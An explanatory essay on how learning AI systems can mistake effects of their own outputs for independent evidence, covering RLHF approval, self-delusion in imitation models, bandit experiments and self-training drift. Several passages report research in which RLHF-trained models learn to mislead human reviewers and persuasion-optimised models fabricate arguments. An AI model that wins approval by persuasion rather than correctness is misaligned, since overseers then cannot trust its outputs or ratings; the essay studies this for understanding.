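# When an AI system mistakes the effects of its own outputs for independent evidence

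## What makes a signal evidence, and how a system's own output weakens it

An AI system that learns from feedback can mistake the effects of its own outputs for independent evidence that those outputs were right. This can happen because its earlier outputs have often already reached the people, records and surroundings it learns from, and may have changed them.

Suppose a chatbot gives a fluent, confident answer to a technical question, and a reviewer is persuaded by it and clicks "approve". The developers then use that approval to train the next version as if it proved the answer was good. The answer may well have been good, but some of the approval was due to the confident tone, which could have persuaded the reviewer of a wrong answer too.

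The chatbot is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers, summaries or code. Developers commonly refine such models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, people rate a set of outputs, developers train a reward model to imitate those ratings, and they then adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. Developers use a reward model because asking people to rate every output would cost too much. The reward model reproduces the raters' weaknesses, including their readiness to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long.

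### How much an approval is worth

An *output* is anything the system produces that can affect the world or its later data, such as an answer, a prediction, a recommendation, a note or an action. A *signal* is whatever the system or its developers later learn from, such as a rating, a click, a label or a test result.

A signal supports a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The strength of that support is measured by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the signal if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the earlier odds of the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, even if the signal looks impressive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, some philosophers and statisticians, known as likelihoodists, would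 confine the study of evidence to likelihood ratios whose probabilities are completely objective. A reviewer's approval is hard to fit into this approach because its ratio depends on what the reviewer has just read.

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are right, and a reviewer approves 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of an approval is 80/30, or about 2.7. Out of 200 answers, the reviewer approves 110, of which 80 are right, so an approval raises the probability that an answer is right from 50% to 73%.

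Now the chatbot presents all its answers more persuasively, but nothing else about them changes. Half are still right, and the reviewer approves 90% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones.

| | Plain presentation | Persuasive presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved, out of 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Wrong answers approved, out of 100 | 30 | 75 |
| Approvals among all 200 answers | 110 (55%) | 165 (82.5%) |
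| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Probability that an approved answer is right | 73% | 55% |
| Probability assigned by a learner that keeps the old ratio | 73% | 73% |

Of the 55 extra approvals, 45 went to wrong answers, although the higher approval rate makes the chatbot look much improved. An approval is now only slightly better than a coin toss as a guide to whether an answer is right.

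A learner that keeps the old ratio still gives every approved answer a 73% chance of being right. Its estimate for rejected answers is also wrong, though by less, at 22% when the correct figure is now 29%. Averaged over all 200 answers, the learner estimates that the chatbot is right 64% of the time. The true figure is still 50%, so the change of style has made the learner overestimate the chatbot's accuracy by 14 points.

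With these numbers, a careful learner could notice that something was wrong, because under the old rates even a chatbot that was always right would win only 80% approval. Milder persuasion cannot be detected this way. An approval rate of 70% could come from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time and is judged by the original reviewer, or from one that is right half the time and is judged by a reviewer who approves 85% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones. The learner cannot tell which from the approvals alone. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves a general version of this for reports from AI agents: identical sets of reports can justify different conclusions depending on where they came from, so no method that uses only the reports can always tell repetition from corroboration.

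### Two causes of one signal

The problem is easiest to see in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Two arrows lead to the approval, one from whether the answer is right and one from how the chatbot put it. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) uses the textbook diagram of this shape, in which either rain or a sprinkler may have made a lawn wet. A wet lawn is a reason to suspect rain, but a much weaker one to someone who knows the sprinkler has been running. The chatbot's developers are like people who turned the sprinkler on themselves, and if they record only the approval, they lose what they knew about how the chatbot put the answer.

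Inferring rain from a wet lawn requires knowing how likely the lawn is to be wet with and without rain, both when the sprinkler is on and when it is off. The four corresponding probabilities in the reviewer example are 80%, 30%, 90% and 75%. A learner that keeps the old ratio is still using the first two, which correspond to the lawn before the sprinkler came on.

The *self-caused signal* is the part of a signal that the system's own earlier output produces whether or not that output was right. Here it consists of the approvals that the presentation would have won whether the answer was right or wrong. If persuasion always worked, the reviewer would approve everything, so the whole signal would be self-caused, the ratio would be 1, and an approval would carry no information about the answer.

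Not all influence on a reviewer weakens the evidence. Suppose the chatbot shows its working so that the reviewer can check each step, and the reviewer then approves 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The output has still shaped these approvals, but the ratio has risen to 9.5, and an approval now supports a 90% probability that the answer is right. Meanwhile, the approval rate has dropped slightly, from 55% to 52.5%. Whether influence weakens the evidence depends on its effect on the ratio, and the approval rate is a poor guide to that effect. Pilditch and colleagues make the related point that witnesses who depend on one another can sometimes be more informative than independent ones, and that people tend to miss this.

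*Independent evidence* here means a signal whose probability depends on whether the output was right and not on anyone having made or seen the output. An examiner who solved the problem before reading the chatbot's answer can supply it, and so can an answer key written beforehand. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew a similar distinction between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which can alter the events they describe (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). The outcome is a fair test of a private prediction, but a public prediction may have helped to bring the outcome about.

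This sense is close to the usual one in statistics and philosophy, which concerns two or more pieces of evidence. For a claim *h* and signals *e*₁ and *e*₂, the rule that always holds is

P(*e*₁ and *e*₂ | *h*) = P(*e*₁ | *h*) × P(*e*₂ | *h* and *e*₁).

The last term is the probability of the second signal given the claim and the first signal. We can drop *e*₁ from that term and multiply the separate probabilities only under independence conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immediate Consequences of the Independent Evidence Conditions* sets out. Pilditch and colleagues give the example of two friends who both expect a thunderstorm tomorrow. Their agreement is reassuring until it turns out that both heard the same radio forecast. With a learning system, the shared source can be the system's own earlier output.

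### What counts as mistaking one for the other

A learner mistakes its own effects for independent evidence if its update rule, the procedure that turns new signals into changed estimates or a changed model, gives a self-caused signal the weight of an outside observation. This does not require a conscious belief, so even a spreadsheet could make the mistake. Many training procedures never compute a figure like 73%. They push the model towards whatever reviewers approved, by an amount that does not depend on how the approval came about, and the result is much the same.

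Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that machine learning algorithms are commonly designed on the assumption that their decisions do not influence the world. For instance, designers of content recommenders may treat each user as a new draw from a fixed population, even though the recommended content can change people's tastes or drive them away.

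A system can even recognise that several sources repeat the same evidence and still fail to discount the repetition. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) contains 100 fictional cases in which several web pages repeat a claim from one weak source. When asked directly about the sources, the language model GPT-4o judged 97 of the 100 cases correctly. But when the next step in the process received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict to the summary cut that number to 3. The pages were not the model's earlier outputs, so these results concern a closely related problem.

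Ordinary noise affects approvals differently from persuasion. If the original reviewer hit the wrong button one time in ten, they would approve 74% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones. An approval would then imply a 69% chance that the answer is right, down from 73%, and the overall approval rate would barely change. Unrelated slips also tend to cancel out when more reviewers look at the same answer. Persuasion pushes reviewers in the same direction, so asking a hundred more people to read the same persuasive text does little to correct the error. Because training rewards approval, the chatbot can also learn to be more persuasive, but it can't learn to cause random slips in its favour.

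Deliberate deception is also distinct from this error. Wen and colleagues studied models that became more misleading under a standard training procedure, though its designers did not intend this. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for shifting people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour. It also reports that the fabrications among the model's arguments could come from deception or from hallucination, in which a model produces falsehoods without intending to mislead. Intent may matter a good deal for choosing a remedy, but it doesn't change the arithmetic, because 90% and 75% give a ratio of 1.2 whether or not the persuasion was deliberately deceptive. A system could also deceive its reviewers without this error occurring, if its developers knew about the deception and gave the approvals no more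 weight than they deserved.

A system's influence can also make a correct output look wrong. In *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, Kim describes a system that correctly predicts that a person will withdraw from social life and responds with help that works. The person becomes more sociable, so the prediction appears to have failed in a simple comparison with the outcome. A system that instead narrowed the person's activities could score better by making its prediction come true.

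A self-caused signal is still good evidence about what the output does. If nothing else has changed, the rise in approvals from 55% to 82.5% measures fairly well how much the new presentation sways reviewers. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 participants chose whether to take one box or two in each of five rounds, and saw each time what an AI had predicted. Where the AI always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose over the rounds because the participants adapted to it. Since its predictions never changed, the rise is sound evidence that it influenced participants, but not that its forecasting improved. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, state the corresponding rule that a system can learn from the effects of its own actions but not from the fact that it took them.

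### Four settings in which the loop closes

The loop closes when a system learns from a signal that its own output helped to cause. This happens in four main settings, which differ in what takes the place of the reviewer.

The reviewer's case, approval after persuasion, usually arises in RLHF. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF raised human approval while barely raising correctness.

When a system learns from live users, the reviewer is replaced by people who don't know they are reviewing anything. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video platform whose model predicts that a visitor will like a video. The platform displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it, and the click then looks like confirmation of the prediction. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a traffic service predicts a quiet road and drivers fill it.

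In self-training, a model learns from labels, text or scores that it produced itself, possibly with no outside reviewer. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such self-generated evaluation as prone to biases that the training loop can amplify, including models' preference for their own outputs. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of systems that repeatedly revise themselves, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn that the scores used to accept a change can rise while correctness by an external measure falls. If the system may also revise its evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect only a change in what is measured. Bara's analysis sets a limit on what such a loop can add, since reports derived solely from a fixed body of evidence cannot contain more information about the truth than that evidence, however many reports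 there are.

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, to pursue a goal over many steps. It may write a guess in its notes and read it days later as a record, or change a file and then observe the changed file as a fact about its surroundings. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studies agents with this kind of memory, where a new observation conflicts with the agent's own earlier entries. An agent that gives the two equal weight is treating its old guess as independent evidence.

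## Why a system must not treat its own actions as observations

A system can mistake its own effects for evidence even when nobody reacts to its output. In the simplest case, its action becomes part of the record it uses to predict what comes next, and the system then treats the action as if someone better informed had taken it. Ortega and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind analysed this case in 2021.

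Suppose a model learns to imitate an expert from recordings of what the expert did, what happened, and what the expert did next. It can become very good at predicting the expert's next move. The obvious way to turn it into an agent is to have it carry out whatever move it predicts. A language model writes in much the same way. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), adds a token drawn from that prediction to the text, and predicts again from the longer text. Ortega and colleagues show that a model can go wrong when it acts on its predictions, however accurate they are.

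### The prize and the frog

Their example has two boxes, one with a prize inside and the other with a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. θ is the number of the box with the prize, *a* is the box that the player opens, and *o* is what the player finds, with +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog. An expert who knows θ always opens the box with the prize. The model learns from many recordings of the expert's games, which include *a* and *o* but not θ.

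First, let the model watch the expert play. Before the expert moves, the model can only average over the two arrangements:

P(*a* = 1) = P(*a* = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) + P(*a* = 1 | θ = 2) P(θ = 2) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

Then the expert opens box 1. The expert knows where the prize is and would open this box only if the prize were in it, so P(θ = 1 | *a* = 1) = 1, and the model correctly predicts the prize with certainty.

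Now the model plays by itself. It draws a box from its own prediction, which gives each box an even chance, and gets box 1. If it processes this choice exactly as it processed the expert's, it again predicts the prize with certainty, even though it will find a frog half the time. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had drawn that one.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. It arises because θ is a *confounder*, a hidden factor that influences both the action and the outcome. In the recordings, the prize's location determined which box the expert opened, but it has no influence on the model's coin.

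### The factor that has to go

Probability theory has separate notations for the two situations. *Conditioning* on an action, written P(θ | *a*), treats it as a fact that someone has observed, which also changes beliefs about its causes. *Intervening*, written P(θ | do(*a*)), treats the action as something the system set by itself, so that it says nothing about the hidden causes that would normally have led to it. After the player has opened a box and looked inside, the two rules give these beliefs about where the prize was:

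P(θ | *a*, *o*) = P(θ) P(*a* | θ) P(*o* | θ, *a*) / Σ P(θ′) P(*a* | θ′) P(*o* | θ′, *a*)

P(θ | do(*a*), *o*) = P(θ) P(*o* | θ, *a*) / Σ P(θ′) P(*o* | θ′, *a*)

The sums run over both possible values θ′. The formulas differ only in the factor P(*a* | θ), the probability that the player opens this box given where the prize is. For the expert, it is 1 if the prize is in the box and 0 if it isn't, so the choice is conclusive evidence. For the coin, it is ½ either way, so the choice provides no evidence and the factor cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. Dropping P(*a* | θ) therefore follows from Bayes's rule once the formula describes the player who actually chose the box.

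The predictions before the box is open follow directly. For box 1 they are:

P(*o* = +1 | *a* = 1) = Σ P(*o* = +1 | θ, *a* = 1) P(θ | *a* = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

P(*o* = +1 | do(*a* = 1)) = Σ P(*o* = +1 | θ, *a* = 1) P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The factor P(*o* | θ, *a*) stays in both rules, so a model that intervenes still learns from what it finds. If box 1 turns out to hold a frog, it infers that the prize was in box 2. The conditioning model gave the frog a probability of zero, so its formula now divides zero by zero, which is undefined. The failure is less severe when the expert is imperfect. If the expert had picked the right box 90% of the time, the conditioning model would predict the prize with 90% probability instead of the correct 50%, but it could recover after seeing the frog.

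Knowing which factor to drop requires knowing what causes what. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the action came before the arrangement of the boxes and determined it, intervening would change beliefs about θ just as much as conditioning does. For example, if a stagehand slipped the prize into whichever box the player reached for, the player could count on getting it. Yet recordings of that game would look the same as recordings of the expert, with box 1 and a prize in half of them and box 2 and a prize in the other half. A model could not learn from any amount of such data which game it was about to play.

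Conventional control engineering and reinforcement learning mostly avoid this mistake. According to Ortega and colleagues, practitioners treat the action as a value set from outside the probability model, so they reach the second formula without discussing interventions. The risk is greater for a model that uses the same mechanism to predict actions and observations, as a language model does with its own words and everyone else's.

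### A bandit with five arms

In the box game, one look inside gives the answer. Ortega and colleagues also describe an example in which each outcome is only a hint. It is a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or arms, without knowing which pays best. Each of the five arms is equally likely to be the best. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The model is given these figures, along with how often an expert pulls each arm: 60% of the time for the best and 10% for each of the other four. Its task is to imitate that expert for twenty rounds without being told which arm is best.

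An expert is six times as likely to pull an arm when it is the best arm as when another arm is. The best arm is three times as likely to pay out as any other, and a third as likely not to. After a single pull, the conditioning model multiplies the evidence from the pull by the evidence from its result, while the intervening model uses only the result.

| Effect of the model's first pull | Conditioning | Intervening |
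|---|---|---|
| Change in the arm's odds against each rival, if it pays | 6 × 3 = 18 | 3 |
| Change in the arm's odds against each rival, if it does not pay | 6 × ⅓ = 2 | ⅓ |
| Probability that the arm is best, if it pays (20% before) | 82% | 43% |
| Probability that the arm is best, if it does not pay (20% before) | 33% | 8% |

When a model conditions on its own action as if it were an observation, pulling an arm and getting no reward raises the probability that the arm is the best from 20% to 33%. The model treats its own choice as an expert's recommendation, which outweighs the evidence from the missing reward. The probability can fall only when the model pulls a different arm.

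Ortega and colleagues show three runs under each rule, with the best arm labelled 1. In the first conditioning run, the model pulled arm 3 in nineteen of the twenty rounds and collected only five payouts. In another, it pulled arm 2 fourteen times, including nine in a row immediately after its only pull of arm 1, in round ten, had paid. In the remaining run, it settled on arm 1 after five rounds, so the faulty rule can still lead to the best arm if the early choices happen to favour it.

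All three intervening runs took longer to commit, trying four or five different arms, and then pulled arm 1 in at least four of the last five rounds. Their rule is equivalent to *Thompson sampling*, in which the player picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts as if it were true. Under broad conditions, this strategy converges to what the expert would do.

Three runs of each kind illustrate the difference but are far too few for a statistical test. The table above is better evidence because it follows from the stated probabilities and doesn't depend on luck.

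### When the error disappears

The two rules agree if there is no hidden confounder. If the boxes had glass lids, for example, the model could see the prize as well as the expert can. The expert's choice would then give the model no new information, and the model would make the same prediction whether it conditioned or intervened on the action.

The error also becomes negligible if observations are very informative about the hidden factor. In the bandit, suppose the best arm paid 99% of the time and the others 1%. A first pull that paid nothing would cut the arm's probability from 20% to about 1.5% under conditioning and 0.3% under intervening. The conditioning model would still give its own choice six times too much weight, but the outcome would outweigh it. Ortega and colleagues expect many practical domains to be safe for this reason.

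Language is a harder case. The hidden factor is whatever the writers of the training text knew, intended or felt but did not write down. The model should condition on the user's words as observations, but treat its own earlier words as actions. Ortega and colleagues describe a four-word text in which a person supplies the first and third words and the model supplies the second. The correct prediction of the fourth is P(*x*₄ | *x*₁, do(*x*₂), *x*₃), which in general differs from the ordinary P(*x*₄ | *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃). The difference is small if the prompt gives a lot of information about the hidden factor, but it can be large if the prompt is vague and the model cannot find out more. They imagine an ordering system that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that it is tacos, and then goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again.

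A related problem in imitation learning is called *causal confusion*. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recounts the classic example of a driving system that learns from images that include the dashboard, and so learns to brake whenever the brake light is already on. The system relies on the wrong cue. Research on this problem usually assumes that the right cue is also somewhere in the images, so better use of the existing data can help. In the box game, the record doesn't contain the right cue.

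### Teaching a model the difference

Nobody writes the do-operator into a large neural network by hand, but Ortega and colleagues show how training with two different error signals could teach the network not to treat its own actions as observations.

*Factual teaching* is for observations. The model predicts what will happen next, and training then penalises it more heavily the less probability it gave to what actually happened. Developers usually train predictive models this way.

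In *counterfactual teaching*, which is used for actions, the model predicts which action the expert would take, samples an action from that prediction, and carries it out. The expert, who can see the hidden factor, then reveals what they would have done in the same position. Training penalises the model for giving the expert's action too little probability, but the game continues from the model's action, not the expert's.

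In the box game, this means the model is trained on its own choices and their real consequences. When it opens box 1, the prize is in box 2 half the time. The most accurate prediction after its own action is therefore ½, and a sufficiently flexible model will learn it. Its actions provide no information about θ, because it sampled them without access to θ, but the contents of the boxes remain informative.

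The method needs an expert who is available throughout training to comment on situations that the model got itself into. Recorded demonstrations cannot replace the expert. Suppose a recording shows the expert opening box 1 and finding the prize, but the model chooses box 2. The recording doesn't show what would happen next. A trainer might switch to a recording that begins with box 2, but the expert in that game opened box 2 because the prize was there. The model would again see a choice followed by a prize, which teaches it the delusion that the trainer wanted to remove. Collecting more recordings doesn't help, because the expert opened the box with the prize in all of them. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem and argued that any solution would have to add assumptions about what the hidden factor could be.

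In a conversation, the same word can come from the model or the user, and these are in effect two different symbols. With a vocabulary of two words, an ordinary model has to handle 2³ = 8 possible three-word histories, but a model that also tracks who produced each word has to handle 4³ = 64. Training would have to cover each word in both roles.

Ortega and colleagues see a parallel in the brain. When the motor system issues a command, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then account for the body's own movements instead of mistaking them for outside events. Researchers have suggested that this is why people can't tickle themselves. This is only an analogy, but it shows the kind of information missing from a bare record of actions and observations.

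### Do trained models make the error?

Everything so far concerns an idealised model that applies the rules of probability perfectly to its training data. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models have the same problem. In its example, a model that can't identify the author of a research paper guesses "Maxwell". At the next step, its input includes the statement that Maxwell is the author. In the training text, people who wrote such statements usually had a reason to, so the model continues as though the authorship were established and invents further details based on it.

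Douglas and colleagues stress that a bigger model or more data of the same kind would not fix this, since even a perfect predictor of the training text would behave this way. They also describe a related error about the player's future moves. In a game of three rounds, a player who chooses diamonds every time is certain to win, and one who starts with hearts wins half the time whatever they choose later. Among players who choose at random, only a third of the winners started with diamonds, because most who did so lost by choosing differently later. A model that imitates those winners treats its first move as a sign that the player is careless, so it starts with hearts two times out of three, even though it would have played the remaining rounds correctly.

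The researchers' remedy is to train the model further on games it has played itself, labelled with the true results. They tried this on a padlock with fifteen switches. The correct setting for ten switches was the same in every game, and the other five varied. The experts in the training data always knew the full code, and a small network trained on their games expected the lock to open far too often when it was guessing. Further training on the network's own games, with failed attempts marked as failures, cut the researchers' measure of delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. The network's success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the training mainly corrected what the model expected from its moves.

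This remedy works because the labels come from the lock, whose response doesn't depend on what the model expects. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining on self-generated text without such a check would only confirm the delusion. Douglas and colleagues suggest that RLHF, which also trains a model on its own outputs, may reduce the problem in language models, but they did not test this at full scale, and RLHF relies on reviewers, who are less neutral than a lock.

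Some direct evidence comes from language models playing bandits. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on histories of randomly chosen actions, with the last action repeated up to a hundred times. The repetition was therefore no evidence that the action was good. Yet the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The conditioning model in the five-armed example behaves similarly. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from supervised pre-training, in which a model learns to continue other people's text.

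The version with 27 billion parameters chose the most frequent action only 14% of the time. This doesn't necessarily contradict the argument that making a model larger doesn't fix the problem, because the histories included the payouts, and a more capable model may make better use of informative observations. The larger model tended to stick with the best of the few arms it had tried and left others unexplored. This is a different weakness, because a model can be greedy in how it uses real payouts without treating its own choices as evidence.

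It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is overrating its early wins or its own first choice. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek favoured one of two equally good arms, whereas people divided their choices about equally. The models almost always began with the same arm, and its early wins then made them more likely to keep choosing it.

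### Recognising one's own text

A model that could tell its own words from other people's would have part of what it needs to avoid mistaking its own outputs for independent evidence. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, present evidence that many models can. They measured *entropy*, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens and high when it spreads probability over many. Five language models answered the same twenty questions, and each then processed all five sets of answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own text. Because this was true of all five models, the result can't be explained by one model's writing being easier to predict.

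The difference comes from *post-training*, the stage at which developers turn a raw text predictor, or base model, into an assistant. The base version of Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, showed almost no difference between text from its post-trained version and text from other models. G. and Lindsey summarise the effect in post-trained models as entropy three to four times lower on their own text, across model families and sizes. But in their comparison by size, the gap was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy here) in models with about 70 billion. A gap of that size means roughly 10 to 33% fewer plausible next tokens. The ratio can still be large because a model's entropy on its own text is often close to zero.

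In the bandit, it was correct to give one's own action no weight as evidence about the hidden factor. The effect G. and Lindsey observed, however, comes with greater confidence. They traced part of it to an internal representation of surprise, meaning how unlikely the latest token was under the model's previous prediction. When they artificially pushed this representation towards low surprise, the next prediction became more confident. A model's own words tend to be low in surprise, so reading them makes its next prediction more confident.

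A model's low entropy on its own text can reflect a plan for what to write next, so it doesn't prove that the model has mistaken its output for evidence. Someone halfway through a sentence has a good idea of how it will end, whether or not the sentence is true. G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models settle on a topic before they write the first token of an answer, and that forcing a different opening on them raises their entropy. Some of the models' extra confidence on their own text is therefore justified by their plans. Finding the mistake requires measuring a model's confidence in a claim about the world.

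*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested how seeing its own earlier answer affects a model. The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, which chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers recorded its answer and its confidence, then asked for a final answer, sometimes with the first one visible and sometimes with it hidden. The model had just produced the first answer from the same knowledge, so seeing it added no evidence, yet the model's confidence in that answer rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the first answer was hidden and no advice arrived, the model's confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly. When the answer was visible, the model was overconfident by 21 percentage points. Averaged over all conditions, including those with advice from a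 supposed second model, it changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden.

Simple copying doesn't account for this. In a version with easy questions about even numbers, the researchers replaced the model's answer with a wrong one, and the model changed it 74.5% of the time. In a more revealing test, they showed the model an answer but told it that a different language model had given it. The bias vanished, and the model changed its mind in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. A careful reasoner would do roughly the reverse, because another model's answer might reflect something it had missed, while its own answer could only repeat what it already knew.

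That last result also makes it doubtful that Ortega's mechanism is the whole explanation. If the model were treating a stated answer as coming from someone informed, an answer from another system should have influenced it too. Kumaran and colleagues instead propose a drive for self-consistency, like the human tendency to think better of an option after choosing it. The model's output raises its confidence in that output, which is the error described here, but the cause in these models is unsettled.

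Larger and newer models behave similarly when they judge their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models up to GPT-5 tended to rate the same code as more correct when it appeared in the conversation as their own earlier turn than when a user presented it. The effect was strongest for code they had just written. Telling a model that it was the author did little, so labeling text with its author may not be enough to make a model give its own outputs less weight.

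Models are also inconsistent at explicitly recognizing which text is their own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted foreign text into models' own turns. Even Claude Opus 4.5 detected it only in part, and whether a model noticed an insertion often didn't match whether it resisted the insertion's influence. G. and Lindsey found that in Llama 3.1, the ability to report such insertions relies on a different internal mechanism from the one that lowers entropy. In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) trained a very small network that allowed for its own actions when predicting what it would observe, although its internal state held hardly any readable trace of having recently acted. A toy network is weak evidence about large models, but it suggests that a system could discount its own actions without being able to report them.

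G. and Lindsey's results on training support the same conclusion. In one family of models, the entropy gap was already present after the models learned to imitate example answers, before any training on text they had generated themselves. That stage includes nothing like counterfactual teaching, in which a model acts without knowing what the expert knows and then sees the consequences, so there is little reason to expect it to teach a model that its own statements are worthless as evidence. The experiments used simple prompts and models well behind the current frontier, and did not cover agents, whose own notes are mixed with web pages, files and other outside material.

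Asking a model to reconsider its answers can raise its confidence almost to certainty. In a small experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned about 200 mathematical questions and answered them. The researchers then repeatedly asked it to reason further and answer again, showing it all its earlier attempts each time. After one repetition, its confidence was close to certainty, but its answers were no more accurate than before.

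## How the error compounds when the system keeps updating

A system that keeps learning acts on its latest estimate and then learns from the result, so an early error can shape the data that might have corrected it. Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory, is a simple example. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats.

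The urn represents a learner that estimates what share of cases in the world are red. The balls are its data, and the share of red balls is its estimate. The learner samples a case from its own estimate instead of looking at a new one, and counts it as an observation. The first two balls represent complete ignorance, with every share between 0 and 1 equally likely.

### An urn that learns from itself

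If *R* of the *N* balls are red, the next ball added is red with probability *R*/*N*. The expected share of red after it is added is (*R* + *R*/*N*)/(*N* + 1), which simplifies to *R*/*N*. So the average share stays at one half.

The share of red balls does change within individual runs. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the main result, which is that the share in each run settles on a fixed value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, that value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely.

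A learner that takes those 98 draws for real observations will report a standard deviation (a measure of uncertainty) of at most 0.05. If 80 of the 100 balls are red, it estimates 80%, give or take 4 points. But its estimates vary across runs with a standard deviation of 0.29, about the same as its initial uncertainty. It has learned nothing about the world, yet with 10,000 balls it would report an uncertainty of at most 0.005.

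No test on the sequence of colours alone can reveal that the learner generated its own data. The probability of a sequence depends only on how many of each colour it contains, not on their order, so a single run looks exactly like tosses of a coin with a fixed bias.

The more real data a system starts with, the less it drifts. If the urn starts with 7 red and 3 black balls, the final share of red has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points around 70%. If it starts with 700 and 300, the standard deviation is only 1.4 points. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) finds the same pattern in models that retrain on their own text or images, provided that the errors in refitting average out and the model samples exactly from its estimate.

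Developers often adjust a model's probabilities before sampling, using a setting called temperature to make likely outputs even likelier or to even the probabilities out. If the learner squares its probabilities before sampling, for example, an estimate of 60% red produces red 69% of the time. Marchi and colleagues prove that, without enough outside data, any such sharpening eventually leaves a model with only a few outputs. Evening out the probabilities makes all the remaining outputs about equally common. Either way, the model loses the information in the original data.

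### How much outside data helps

Now let a fraction ε of the new data come from the world, where the true share of red is *p*. The rest still comes from the learner's own estimate, *x*. A new data point is red with probability ε*p* + (1 − ε)*x*. Adding it to *n* existing points gives an expected estimate of

[*nx* + ε*p* + (1 − ε)*x*] / (*n* + 1).

Subtracting *p* shows what happens to the gap between estimate and truth:

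expected new gap = [1 − ε/(*n* + 1)] × old gap.

Each new data point closes a smaller fraction of the gap than the last because it is added to a larger dataset. Multiplying together the fractions that remain after each point gives an expected gap that shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−ε). Cutting the gap tenfold therefore takes 10^(1/ε) times as much data.

| Share of new data from outside | Growth in data needed to cut the expected gap tenfold | Expected gap left after 98 draws, starting from two balls |
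|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 times | 2% |
| 50% | 100 times | 15% |
| 25% | 10,000 times | 39% |
| 10% | 10 billion times | 69% |
| 1% | 10^100 times | 96% |

When 10% of the data is real, about ten of the 98 draws are real observations. If the learner had used only those ten, the expected gap would have fallen to 17% of its original size instead of 69%. Including its own samples left a larger gap because they diluted the real data. Eighteen real observations alone would cut the expected gap to a tenth of its original size, while the mixture would need about 25 billion data points, 2.5 billion of them real, to do the same.

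The calculation assumes that the outside data are unbiased, that the truth stays fixed, and that the learner samples exactly from its estimate and keeps every data point forever with equal weight. It gives the average over many runs, and single runs vary around that average. Pemantle discusses a related urn in which each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour. The share of red is certain to approach one half, but at the rate Pemantle gives, halving the remaining gap requires multiplying the number of balls by more than 10^150.

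In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves the same rate for language models retrained on a growing pool of real and generated text. The result is very different if developers discard old generated text and train each new model only on fresh data and the latest model's output. With 10% fresh data, the gap then shrinks by a tenth each round, so 22 rounds cut it tenfold. Hardt's calculation assumes unlimited data in each round. With limited samples, repeated refitting also reduces the variety of a model's output.

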